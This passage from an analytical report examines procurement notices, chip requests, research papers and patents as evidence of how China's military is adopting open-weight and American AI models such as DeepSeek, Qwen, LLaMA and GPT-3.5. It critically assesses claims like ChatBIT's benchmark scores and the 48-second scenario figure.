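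If two separate units posted the notices, that would show that demand for DeepSeek in cyber training had spread. If one unit advertised the same purchase twice, that would suggest it had trouble buying the system, which is nearly the opposite of rapid adoption. Anyone who counts the notices as separate cases is assuming that they came from different units.

The evidence goes no further than a request for a training facility. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their sources offer limited visibility into the PLA's offensive cyber capabilities, but they say the March notice makes clear that the PLA is exploring Chinese models to enhance its cyber operations. "Exploring" is a fair description, but it is less clear whether the purpose is attack, because a range with a realistic automated attacker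 could also train defenders.

### Software development on an isolated network

The strongest case for open weights is the May request for comments. The buyer wanted all four model families to work entirely on an internal military network with no internet access, and planned to use them to develop software and AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks). A hosted model could not meet that condition. The buyer could in theory have negotiated four private licences, but downloading four sets of weights would be much simpler.

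If the project went ahead, there should be evidence of it in later purchases. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of twenty-five H100 chips, leaving no room for the calculations. A matching request for servers some months later would be good evidence that the plan went ahead after the comments.

### The chips buyers want

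The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared characterisation, which usually means modelling how an object appears to radar or to a heat sensor. It said it would use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Together, the two models would fit on three of the chips, and some of the others could plausibly be for physical simulation, given the subject of the research. Language models can write code that calculates radar reflections, but they are not an obvious tool for doing the calculations themselves.

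According to the Reuters investigation, the United States had banned exports of the H100 to China in September 2022, so the laboratory was openly asking suppliers for chips that no American company could legally send it. The request does not show that a supplier delivered any, or that any were in China before the ban.

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They cite these requests in response to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests show that some in the PLA want Nvidia's products, but not how much the PLA depends on them. McFaul and Bresnick say their analysis cannot measure the scale of use.

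Few of these chip requests can be connected to open-weight models. Neither of the two other examples McFaul and Bresnick describe mentions a language model. In July 2025, a buyer wanted a server with Nvidia's H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". In July 2024, a PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour) from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Most buyers in the collection wanted equipment on their own premises.

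An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new". He is surely right about training a leading model from scratch, but his point is weaker for an army that starts with open weights, because the developer has already paid for the most expensive computing. Sixteen H100s are enough to run a 70-billion-weight model for many users or to fine-tune it. But the laboratory could also have used older or Chinese chips, with more trouble, so the request doesn't show that its work depended on H100s.

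Many of the notices in CSET's collection require domestic technology. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA had turned more often to contractors who claimed to use only Chinese-made hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend but did find demand for Huawei's AI chips among PLA affiliates. An organisation as large as the PLA can easily make both kinds of request, since a research laboratory may want the fastest chip it can get while a headquarters may have orders to buy Chinese.

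### Who wins the contracts

Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts they examined for DeepSeek-based tools. They suggest that private firms respond faster to market changes than state-owned ones, which tend to be more cautious. Open weights probably help too, since a small firm can compete on the quality of its application without training a model.

McFaul and colleagues found a more mixed group of winners for AI-related contracts in general. State-owned firms and research institutions with long-standing defence ties were eleven of the top fifteen winners in 2023 and 2024. Among the state firms, CETC, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and NORINCO won the most contracts. But companies that declared no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two categories in the study. A few large state suppliers won many contracts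 each, while many more smaller companies won a few each. Of the 1,560 winning organisations, 25 took 23 percent of the awards.

Cheung and Lau's main example of a private company winning contracts is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, or 100 Trust, from a coal-mining region in northern China. They say it won one of the largest PLA contracts in their group. It is the only wholly private company in a state-backed programme to replace foreign information technology with Chinese products, and it can bid for classified work. Its computers mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. It appears to earn a significant share of its revenue from defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million is about $1.4 million). Its defence customers seem to include the PLA and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation.

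However, those defence contracts were all for AI hardware, which does not quite fit the description of 100 Trust as a builder of DeepSeek tools. The company may sell servers with DeepSeek already installed, which is convenient for customers and helps with marketing. If so, the contracts are strong evidence that the PLA wanted Chinese-made AI servers but weaker evidence about the model, since users could delete DeepSeek and load Qwen instead.

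A contract with 100 Trust also doesn't show whether DeepSeek took part. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but the published statement included no evidence. The House committees give more detail about Zhipu, reporting that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but they don't report what anyone discussed. The visits don't prove a sale, but they are evidence of contact with a developer, which none of the ten notices provides.

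### What the budgets and deadlines suggest

Probasco and colleagues think small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest experiments. The award notices fit this reasonably well. Those with a published price totaled $535.5 million over two years, and most were for relatively small sums. Their value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million between May and December 2023 to $183.2 million in the same months of 2024. If early prototypes had been leading to large orders across the PLA, one might expect a steeper rise. But these figures end before DeepSeek became popular, and follow-up orders may never have been made public.

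Short deadlines are more ambiguous for open-weight models than for other military technology. Three months is little time to develop a new sonar, so a buyer who sets that deadline probably wants a demonstration. But three months is plenty of time to install an existing language model, connect it to a document store and train the staff. A cheap three-month contract could therefore produce either a prototype that nobody uses again or a tool that a whole office uses every day.

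The terms of the NUDT request are better clues, and they suggest that the university expects to keep the product. The supplier has 180 working days, more than eight months, to install the system and get it running, and must provide at least three years of warranty. The university will pay in full within 180 working days after the system passes acceptance. It also requires screenshots, which means that much of the product must exist already. A buyer seeking a prototype would more likely ask for a research report, a test on sample data or a demonstration to experts.

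NUDT also wants the software to record how many people use it, how often and for how long, and the supplier must prepare a usage report each term. These reports would be the best evidence of routine use, since nearly all public evidence about the PLA covers only earlier stages of adoption. But they would go to the university, and the supplier must sign a confidentiality agreement.

### From GLM to Kimi

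The models named in these notices change over time. The October 2024 buyer asked for GLM. DeepSeek appeared in every dated example from 2025, and the laboratory's request also named Qwen. By January 2026 the buyer of the command system's servers asked for both DeepSeek and Qwen, and the May request for comments added Kimi and MiniMax.

This roughly matches how well the Chinese companies have done, and it would be surprising if military buyers had ignored such widely discussed models. But ten notices are far too few to measure market share, and the people who chose them had particular interests. McFaul and Bresnick were writing about American chips, and they also mention requests for models from iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, without describing any. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee is mainly about American businesses that use Chinese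 models, and none of its five main findings mentions PLA purchases in its title. Its investigators had good reason to pick out military notices that named the model families those businesses were using.

If the committees are right about the visits to Zhipu's headquarters, at least one part of the PLA was still in contact with the company in August 2026. GLM is absent from the later notices, so someone relying on the purchasing records alone might conclude that the PLA had lost interest in Zhipu after 2024.

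Buyers may also have changed how they specify models. The October 2024 buyer named one developer's model family. The later medical buyer would accept DeepSeek or Qwen, and the software developers wanted four families side by side. Buyers who list several families are treating the model as a replaceable part. This makes the next stage of adoption harder to track, because an award announcement for the medical contract wouldn't show whether the hospital ended up with DeepSeek or Qwen.

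## Research papers by military authors

Research papers usually explain how a system would be built, because authors have to name their base model, describe their training data and report some kind of test. Procurement notices rarely include this explanation, though they may name a model and a purpose. But researchers can publish a prototype that no soldier requested or will use, so even a good paper is normally evidence only of the design stage.

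### ChatBIT

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a military question-answering model from June 2024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a seven-page paper in a defence technology journal that NUDT publishes. They wanted a model to help with OSINT work and thought existing ones invented too many facts to be reliable. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

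Only two of the paper's six authors worked for the PLA, although headlines described the group as Chinese military researchers. Those two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belonged to different institutes of the Academy of Military Science. Zhang Huaping, the first author, and two others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons and presumably the source of the "BIT" in the name. The sixth was at Minzu University. The paper's grant came from Beijing's municipal science foundation. The Academy's researchers may well have had a military user in mind, but this looks more like a university project with military partners than a system the PLA ordered.

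Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned LLaMA, which university researchers had introduced in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). ChatBIT scored higher by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues concluded from these scores that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information about military subjects.

### What the scores measure

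That conclusion doesn't follow, because all four scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer prepared in advance. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. Many programs also take account of the answer's length when they calculate ROUGE. BLEU measures the share of the answer's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It then averages the four shares and penalises answers that are too short. People usually report all these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

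Suppose the reference answer is "The radar can detect aircraft at 300 kilometres". Here are two possible replies and their scores:

| Reply | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The radar can detect aircraft at 30 kilometres" | 71 | 88 | 71 | 88 |
| "It spots planes up to 300 km away" | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The first reply scores well despite being wrong by a factor of ten, while the correct second reply scores almost nothing. Real tests average over many questions, which evens out some of these distortions, but the average still measures matching wording. An increase of 3.21 on ROUGE-1 means roughly three more matching words for every hundred in the reference answers.

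Fine-tuning is also a good way to raise such scores without teaching a model much. After 100,000 military dialogues, ChatBIT would have picked up the length, tone and vocabulary of Chinese military answers. Vicuna learned from about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, on all sorts of subjects. If the test questions came from the same collection as ChatBIT's training data, ChatBIT had a large advantage that didn't depend on knowing more facts, so it is a little surprising that it won by so few points.

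Researchers in other fields have moved away from these measures. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) left out BLEU because they considered it outdated for judging descriptions of software, and they also paid people to compare the descriptions. Some military tasks have better automatic measures. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* describes software that picks out names, places and weapons from reports. The paper reports that 95.8 percent of the items the software picked out were correct, and that it found 73.5 percent of the items it should have found, but only 65 percent of the weapons and equipment. An intelligence officer could use these figures to decide, for example, that a person still has to read every report for missed weapons.

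A commander would want to know how often ChatBIT is wrong, whether it admits when it doesn't know, and whether it saves the staff time. The paper gives two examples that come closer to addressing this. According to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong. On a second question, about how to evaluate weapons systems, ChatBIT gave a thorough reply and Vicuna a superficial one. Two examples that the researchers picked themselves can't establish an error rate.

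Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had a different objection. In Pomfret and Pang's Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, she called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) that go into most models. The comparison is unfair because those trillions are for training a base model from scratch, while Zhang and colleagues were fine-tuning one, with a collection larger than Vicuna's. But she had reason to doubt that the result was a new capability. LMSYS trained Vicuna-13B in a day on eight A100 chips for about $300. If ChatBIT's records were of similar length, training it would have cost about as much, and almost any university computing department could have done it.

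### How "90 percent" reached ChatBIT

Many readers know ChatBIT for a 90 percent figure that describes a different model, Vicuna. In March 2023 LMSYS announced that Vicuna had achieved more than 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT. The team put 80 questions to several chatbots, then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to compare Vicuna's answers with a rival's and mark each out of ten. Vicuna's total of 638 was 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 was the judge and did not compete. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at marking mathematics and code.

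In November 2024, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation published accounts of ChatBIT on the same day, and both gave the 90 percent figure relative to GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT. Cheung wrote for Jamestown that Vicuna had allegedly reached roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, and linked to the LMSYS post, which had used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna against ChatGPT. Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters that ChatBIT had outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". They didn't name those models, but Vicuna is the only rival in the abstract of the ChatBIT paper, and they interviewed Cheung for the story. The figure almost certainly comes from LMSYS. It's less clear who first replaced ChatGPT with GPT-4, since Zhang and colleagues could have made the mistake before either Cheung or Reuters did.

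Some outlets then left out the other models and reported that ChatBIT was 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, though nobody had tested that. The available results are ChatBIT's small gain over Vicuna in word overlap on military questions, and the scores GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers to 80 general questions. These results can't be combined to compare ChatBIT with GPT-4, because they measure different things on different questions.

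### Which Llama it was

Accounts also disagree about the base model. Zhang and colleagues named LLaMA-13B, which is from the first generation that Meta released in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July of that year and also came in a 13-billion-weight size, so the two are easy to confuse. In their Reuters story, Pomfret and Pang wrote that Meta released "Llama 2 13B" in February 2023, months before Llama 2 came out. Another version of the story refers to an earlier Llama 13B instead. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* repeats the mistake of dating Llama 2 to February. Cheung also connected the model with Llama 2, but the details he gave, a training set of a trillion tokens and a research paper from February 2023, fit the first LLaMA.

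The generation matters because Meta released the two models on different terms. It offered the first LLaMA for non-commercial research and sent the weights only to people who applied, but copies circulated online within weeks. With Llama 2, it let anyone download the weights after accepting a licence that allowed most commercial use. The conditions that Pomfret and Pang quoted, including a ban on "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", come from this later kind of licence. Whether ChatBIT's authors broke Meta's rules depends instead on the terms for the first LLaMA.

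Which version of LLaMA the authors used also matters for release decisions. If they used the first, they could have applied to Meta for it, but they may have used a leaked copy. In that case, ChatBIT would be an example of a restricted release that failed to stay restricted, although people usually cite it as an example of what happens when a company publishes weights openly.

Two other teams of Chinese researchers, both working for arms manufacturers rather than the PLA, did use Llama 2. According to Cheung, a team at AVIC, the aircraft manufacturer, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a second AI system handled the moment-to-moment tactics. The combination improved the reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. The simulation's designers define that score, so the result depends on how well they represented a real radar and its operators. Researchers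 at an institute under NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to run simulated troops in training exercises.

In June 2025, Recorded Future judged that the PLA and the arms industry had "very likely" used foreign models, including Meta's, to create intelligence tools. ChatBIT makes this plausible, as long as "create" doesn't imply that anyone relied on the result. Pomfret and Pang noted that its authors didn't specify whether it had entered service. Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), who all worked at the Academy institute that employed Geng, were more cautious in the same issue of the journal. They asked how models that handle sound and pictures might change OSINT work with audio and video, and wrote that such models were not yet ready for direct use.

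### What PLA authors wrote about DeepSeek

By mid-2025 PLA researchers had turned to DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau collected papers from several military institutions, and most of the papers propose uses for the model. Researchers at NUDT's electronic warfare college thought it could combine data from radars, satellites and drones into a picture of who was transmitting what, so that commanders could respond faster to jamming. Others wanted to run it on drones, unmanned boats and forward fire-control posts, where power is limited and an enemy may cut the connection to headquarters.

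Two technical claims support these proposals. Authors from another NUDT college wrote that DeepSeek's design takes about 40 percent less energy to train than models in GPT-4's class, with equal accuracy. The second claim, from a paper on drone combat in the journal *Aerospace Technology*, is that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on smaller platforms.

Neither claim is much use to someone planning a drone. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or the energy it took to train, so both comparisons must rely on outside estimates. Training energy is also irrelevant to an army that only has to run the model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, storing either model's weights takes at least nine H100 chips, which is more than any small drone can carry. The much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 could plausibly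 fit, but they are weaker, so the large models' accuracy does not carry over to them.

According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too big for small autonomous platforms. They thought the "more compact" V3 would suit these platforms better, but that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The warning about targets suggests that somebody had at least tried the model on a tactical problem. But V3 and R1 are the same size, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. Either the Academy's researchers confused the two models or the summary contains an error.

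Defence research institutes also reported in their evaluations uneven response times, results that others couldn't reproduce when the network was under strain, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Small tests are a serious problem for a weapon. If a model behaves properly in all of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

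Cheung and Lau describe a debate in which some powerful institutions back DeepSeek and others are sceptical. Their endnotes suggest that support and scepticism often appear in the same paper. The NUDT paper with the 40 percent claim is also their source for the worry that openly available code could expose systems to manipulation and data leaks. They cite the drone paper for both DeepSeek's small size and the weaknesses in testing. Cautious academics tend to write this way about a fashionable technology, so the papers are weak evidence that any institution had decided for or against DeepSeek.

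### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University, a civilian university, announced that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of military planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim that October but could not verify it.

The planners' time in the comparison is hard to believe. Forty-eight hours would give them about 17 seconds for each scenario. The researchers said every scenario had its own terrain, variables and arrangement of forces, and a military staff could barely read a description of one in that time. Because both figures are 48, the comparison also looks more like a slogan than a measurement. Perhaps the planners only had to sort the scenarios into broad types, or perhaps nobody timed any planners and 48 hours was an estimate.

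The system processed about 208 scenarios a second. A large language model takes several seconds to write a paragraph, so either the university ran a great many chips in parallel or DeepSeek did not do most of the assessing. More likely, ordinary simulation software ran the scenarios, and DeepSeek turned a planner's request into settings or summarised the results. In that case, most of the speed came from the simulator, and armies have used fast simulators for decades.

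Even if both times are right, they don't show whether the system's assessments were good. A fair test would give the planners and the system the same few dozen scenarios and have experienced officers mark the answers without knowing who produced them. It should also include planners using ordinary simulation software, since a language model would have to improve on their work.

### Papers on distillation

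Two reviews drew attention to distillation in July 2026. Jamestown published Cheung (2026), *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, and a day later Reuters published Baptista (2026), *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, which covered more than 80 papers and patents. The reviews do not independently confirm each other. According to AsiaOne's fuller text of the Reuters story, Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Jamestown shared its research with Reuters, which checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

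The total of 80 also covers many kinds of work. Distillation is a common way to make a model small enough for a cheap computer, and the model being distilled may be Chinese or may not be a language model at all. Cheung noted that most of the public security research involved distilling Chinese models. Neither review separately counts the papers that matter most for American policy, which are those that describe training on the outputs of hosted American models.

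A paper's military connection can be loose. Cheung described one in which researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used an OpenAI model to generate eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Four of the five authors were at Xidian and one was at the police laboratory. The abstract presents a general method for teaching small models to reason in steps and doesn't mention military or police use.

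Another paper comes from the North University of China, which has its roots in the ordnance industry. According to AsiaOne, its researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write artificial training examples for a program that sorts text, which could be used to monitor social media. Anyone who looks up this paper through Cheung's endnotes will probably find the wrong one. Note 13, which should identify it, gives a title about attacks on image-reading models in military command systems. Notes 9 and 10 don't match their sentences either. Judging by the titles, the three citations were mixed up, and the North University paper is the one in note 10, on sorting text with limited hardware. The authors' names in the main text are misplaced in the same way.

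### The code summariser from Unit 96941

Both reviews featured the paper from PLA Unit 96941, in which You Gang and five colleagues used GPT-3.5's summaries of software code to train a local model. AsiaOne reported that they gave GPT-3.5 sensitive military code. That would have been odd, because they wanted a local model to avoid trusting outside ones with classified material.

An American paper from two years earlier suggests a simpler explanation. Su and McMillan, at the University of Notre Dame, trained a model with 350 million weights on GPT-3.5's one-sentence summaries of code, so that organisations unwilling to send their code to a third party could have their own tool. The English abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows theirs almost sentence by sentence, with the same opening definition, the same objection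 to untrusted third parties, the same teacher model and a model of the same size. The main finding also matches. Su and McMillan found no statistically significant difference between their model's summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or conciseness, and Cheung quotes the Chinese authors reporting no significant differences on the same three qualities.

In the Notre Dame experiment, Su and McMillan took about 2.15 million pieces of code from open-source Java programs, none of it military code. They asked GPT-3.5 to describe each piece in a sentence and fine-tuned a small open model called jam on the results. Fifteen people with computing degrees then each compared the two models' summaries of 30 pieces of code. They preferred GPT-3.5's version 52 percent of the time and jam's 46 percent. The finished model ran on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

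You and colleagues may have repeated this experiment with their own code, or they may have reused much of the American work. Publishing a replication is normal, and the two abstracts don't show how much was new. Su and McMillan also released GPT-3.5's answers as a dataset, so the unit could have trained its model without sending OpenAI any requests. In that case, OpenAI would have no record of it. If the small model was jam, the model called "domestic" in AsiaOne's account came from Indiana.

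This makes the paper less alarming than it first appeared. Cheung told Reuters that researchers with military links were trying to transfer expensive reasoning from Western models into smaller ones. Some of the other papers may fit that account, but a program that writes one-sentence descriptions of code does not. Su and McMillan cautioned that a small model can imitate a large one on a single task without matching it on others. The paper does show that people in a PLA unit wanted such a tool on a closed network, and that the method for making one was already public.

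### Who is Unit 96941?

The two reviews also give conflicting descriptions of Unit 96941. AsiaOne calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may be part of the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's land-based missiles.

The PLA gives its units five-digit cover numbers, which they use in public instead of their real names. This lets a unit receive post, sign contracts and publish papers without revealing what it does. According to a reference work on the PLA that Cheung cites, every number beginning with 96 belongs to the Rocket Force. If the reference is up to date, the first two digits are good evidence of which service a unit belongs to, but they don't indicate the unit's job.

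Both descriptions could be correct, because a missile force needs its own intelligence and computer specialists. The paper's subject doesn't help much to decide between them, because any organisation with old, badly documented software would like a program that explains it, whether its staff attack foreign networks or maintain a payroll system. You et al. give only the number, the city and a postcode.

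To identify a unit more firmly, researchers look for other documents with the same number. A procurement notice may include a street address, and a local newspaper may report a visit by officers from the unit. The authors' earlier papers can also help, particularly any published under an institute's name before a reorganisation. AsiaOne doesn't explain how Reuters reached its description, so the published evidence so far supports only "a PLA unit in Beijing, probably in the Rocket Force".

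### Old models and the floor of ability

Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military papers are published one to two years after the work they describe. He concludes that the papers on distillation, which describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, show only the minimum of Chinese ability.

The delay between a model's release and its appearance in a military paper varies. ChatBIT appeared 16 months after Meta released its base model, and the Unit 96941 paper, published in 2025, used a teacher model from 2022. Several of the DeepSeek papers are from June 2025, only five months after R1. Writing about what a model might do takes less time than running an experiment. Many Chinese journals print the date they received a paper, so readers can often separate the editor's delay from the authors'. An old model doesn't prove that the work is old, since researchers with one graphics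 card may choose a small, well-documented model long after better ones have appeared.

A paper can reasonably be treated as a floor on the PLA's abilities. If a PLA team has fine-tuned a model successfully, then the PLA can do at least that, and its secret projects may be more advanced. This holds only if the experiment worked as described and the ability belongs to the PLA. The ChatBIT paper meets both conditions only partly, because it measured word overlap and most of its authors were civilians. The floor it sets is also very low, since it shows that people who work with the PLA could fine-tune a public model on material from the internet, which students all over the world were doing by 2024.

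Other papers are better understood as academic exercises. University researchers and officers in technical posts publish to earn degrees, promotions and grants, and a military application helps get a paper into a military journal. A sound result may still have no influence on what anyone buys. The Xi'an claim doesn't even establish a minimum level of ability without details of what the system did in those 48 seconds.

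Cheung also suspects that the papers show only a small part of this work, because admitting to reliance on American models would embarrass a government that promotes self-reliance. He may be right, but the number of papers can't test his view if few papers are taken to mean that the rest are secret and many are taken to mean that the practice is widespread. The most useful evidence would be signs that a published prototype had acquired users, such as a paper reporting on a year of ChatBIT trials with intelligence analysts, or a military buyer's request for ChatBIT by name. Either would matter far more than a further three-point gain in ChatBIT's ROUGE score.

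## Patents and company claims

Patents, like research papers, describe how somebody would build a system, but the inventors don't have to report a test of it. Companies make claims about later stages of adoption, including contracts and deliveries, usually because they have something to sell. Both inventors and companies often name a base model.

### How to read a Chinese patent

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a number of years, in exchange for a public description of it. Anyone can file an application, but it becomes a patent only if an examiner decides the invention is new, not obvious and could work in principle. The examiner compares the application with earlier documents and does not run the software. So even a granted patent doesn't show that anyone built the system, and is normally evidence of the design stage.

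The Chinese patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after the filing date, or sooner if the applicant asks. Haver lists five PLA applications on using generative AI for intelligence work, filed between June and December 2024. The list appeared in June 2025, so all five applicants must have asked for early publication. Without such a request, an application filed on 13 December, the date of the latest of the five, would not have been published until June 2026. A search in mid-2025 therefore missed an unknown number of applications from 2024. China handles patents on defence secrets through a separate system, so they don't appear unless the authorities declassify them.

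Model names in patents need the most care. Applicants often list every model that could do the job, so that a rival can't get around the patent by replacing one with another. Such a list proves only that the writer had heard of the models. A worked example that gives a model's version, settings and results is much better evidence of use, though the applicants may not have run it.

Many Chinese patents also exist for reasons that have little to do with products. For years local governments paid people to file them. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications and to end their remaining patent subsidies by 2025. Universities consider patents when deciding promotions, and companies can use them to qualify for a lower tax rate. It isn't clear how far the subsidies reached military institutes, but the career incentives probably apply there. Haver takes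 the filings as a sign that the PLA is likely serious about testing and using generative AI for intelligence, but given these incentives, a handful of applications from research bodies is weak support for that.

### The Ordnance Academy's intelligence model

The most detailed patent in Haver's collection comes from an arms manufacturer. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of NORINCO, applied on 24 October 2024 to patent a method for understanding what intelligence a military user needs. It received the patent in May 2025. (The key findings in Haver's report date the filing to December, but the body of the report and its citation of the patent both give October.)

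The inventors start from a military language model based on ChatGLM, the open-weight family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. To adapt it, they would collect five types of intelligence: open sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite imagery, and technical data on weapons. They would organise each type in a suitable structure. Agents' reports, for instance, would go into a database that maps the relationships between spies, agents and contacts. From this material they would compile nine datasets, including one of intelligence reports and one on tactics and strategy.

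The nine datasets feed two others. One takes in new intelligence in real time and helps generate the model's inputs, which is evidently a form of retrieval. The other contains instructions for fine-tuning, and military specialists would check and update it.

For training, the inventors propose parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which engineers train far fewer numbers than the model contains. The most common version, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a separate adjustment to them. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, engineers can represent the adjustment as the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. They then train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. A few graphics cards are enough to do this with a small model, so NORINCO could easily afford the computing.

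The inventors also wrote prompt templates for the model. Each contains a role, an instruction, context, input data and a description of the desired output. In one, the model plays a policymaker, commander or security adviser and responds to intelligence reports. The inventors say their system could support every step of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the results.

The patent shows that people at a NORINCO institute had worked out this design and chosen ChatGLM for it by October 2024, but not whether they trained anything. Haver describes the patent at length but gives no data quantities or test scores and mentions no users. The inventors also wanted to train on several kinds of data at once, but most ChatGLM models then available accepted only text, so pictures and radar signals would have needed another component.

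Getting the data would probably be the hardest part. Agents' reports and intercepted signals belong to intelligence services, which have little reason to give them to an arms manufacturer. In November 2023, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had already listed the difficulty of training models on state secrets among the obstacles to using generative AI for technical intelligence. If NORINCO had overcome that obstacle, it would probably have kept the patent secret, so the public patent looks more like a plan for what a model could do if somebody supplied the data.

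### The PLA's own applications

The five PLA applications that Haver found come from NUDT and three institutes of the Academy of Military Science.

| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy's War Research Institute | Turning online reports of events into datasets for strategic analysis | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | Academy's Systems Engineering Institute | Summaries for OSINT | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Gopher, Chinchilla, Sparrow, ChatGLM-6B, Qwen-VL and others |
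| September 2024 | NUDT | Extracting events from text | Not reported |
| October 2024 | NUDT | Processing satellite imagery | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B |
| December 2024 | Academy's Military Science Information Research Center | Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan |

The Systems Engineering Institute's list shows that naming a model is weak evidence of using it. Google DeepMind described Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow in papers but never released their weights or offered them as a public service. The institute could hardly have tested them, so its inventors were probably surveying the field. The list also includes Llama and ChatGLM, but this is not much better evidence that anyone at the institute used them.

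NUDT's October application is more specific. Its inventors repeatedly name two Meta models with 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, the second of which Meta had trained further to write code. Since they keep naming these exact versions, they have quite likely run them. In their example, a user asks for information about a reconnaissance target. The software identifies that the request concerns satellite survey data and images, prepares the data and analyses the target area.

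However, both Llama models handle only text, so neither could have processed the images. The invention's title refers to "automatic business process generation", which suggests that the language model breaks the request into steps and that other software carries them out. This would be a convenient way to operate existing image-processing tools, but it wouldn't by itself make them better at finding a missile launcher. The diagrams also contain OpenAI's logo, but Haver could not tell whether the inventors had used an OpenAI product.

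The December application names five open-weight families, including BLOOM, from the international research project BigScience. The first inventor is Geng Guotong, one of the two PLA researchers who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. Six months after that paper, Geng's group was still arguing that general models lacked the understanding and judgment that military OSINT requires, and still proposing to fine-tune one. ChatBIT would have been an obvious starting point if it had become a working tool, but Haver does not list it among the application's models. This is weak evidence that the prototype had not been adopted.

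The War Research Institute's inventors wanted to use GPT-3.5 Turbo's interface in fine-tuning their model. Since GPT-3.5 Turbo is a hosted model, the patent application is evidence of interest in American AI but not in open-weight models.

Patents from 2025 show the same shift towards DeepSeek as the procurement notices. Reuters reported that Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, was using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions about "low, slow, small" targets, meaning drones and light aircraft. Its source was a patent filing, which would normally support only the claim that the university proposes to use DeepSeek this way. Reuters cautioned that patents don't necessarily indicate working technology.

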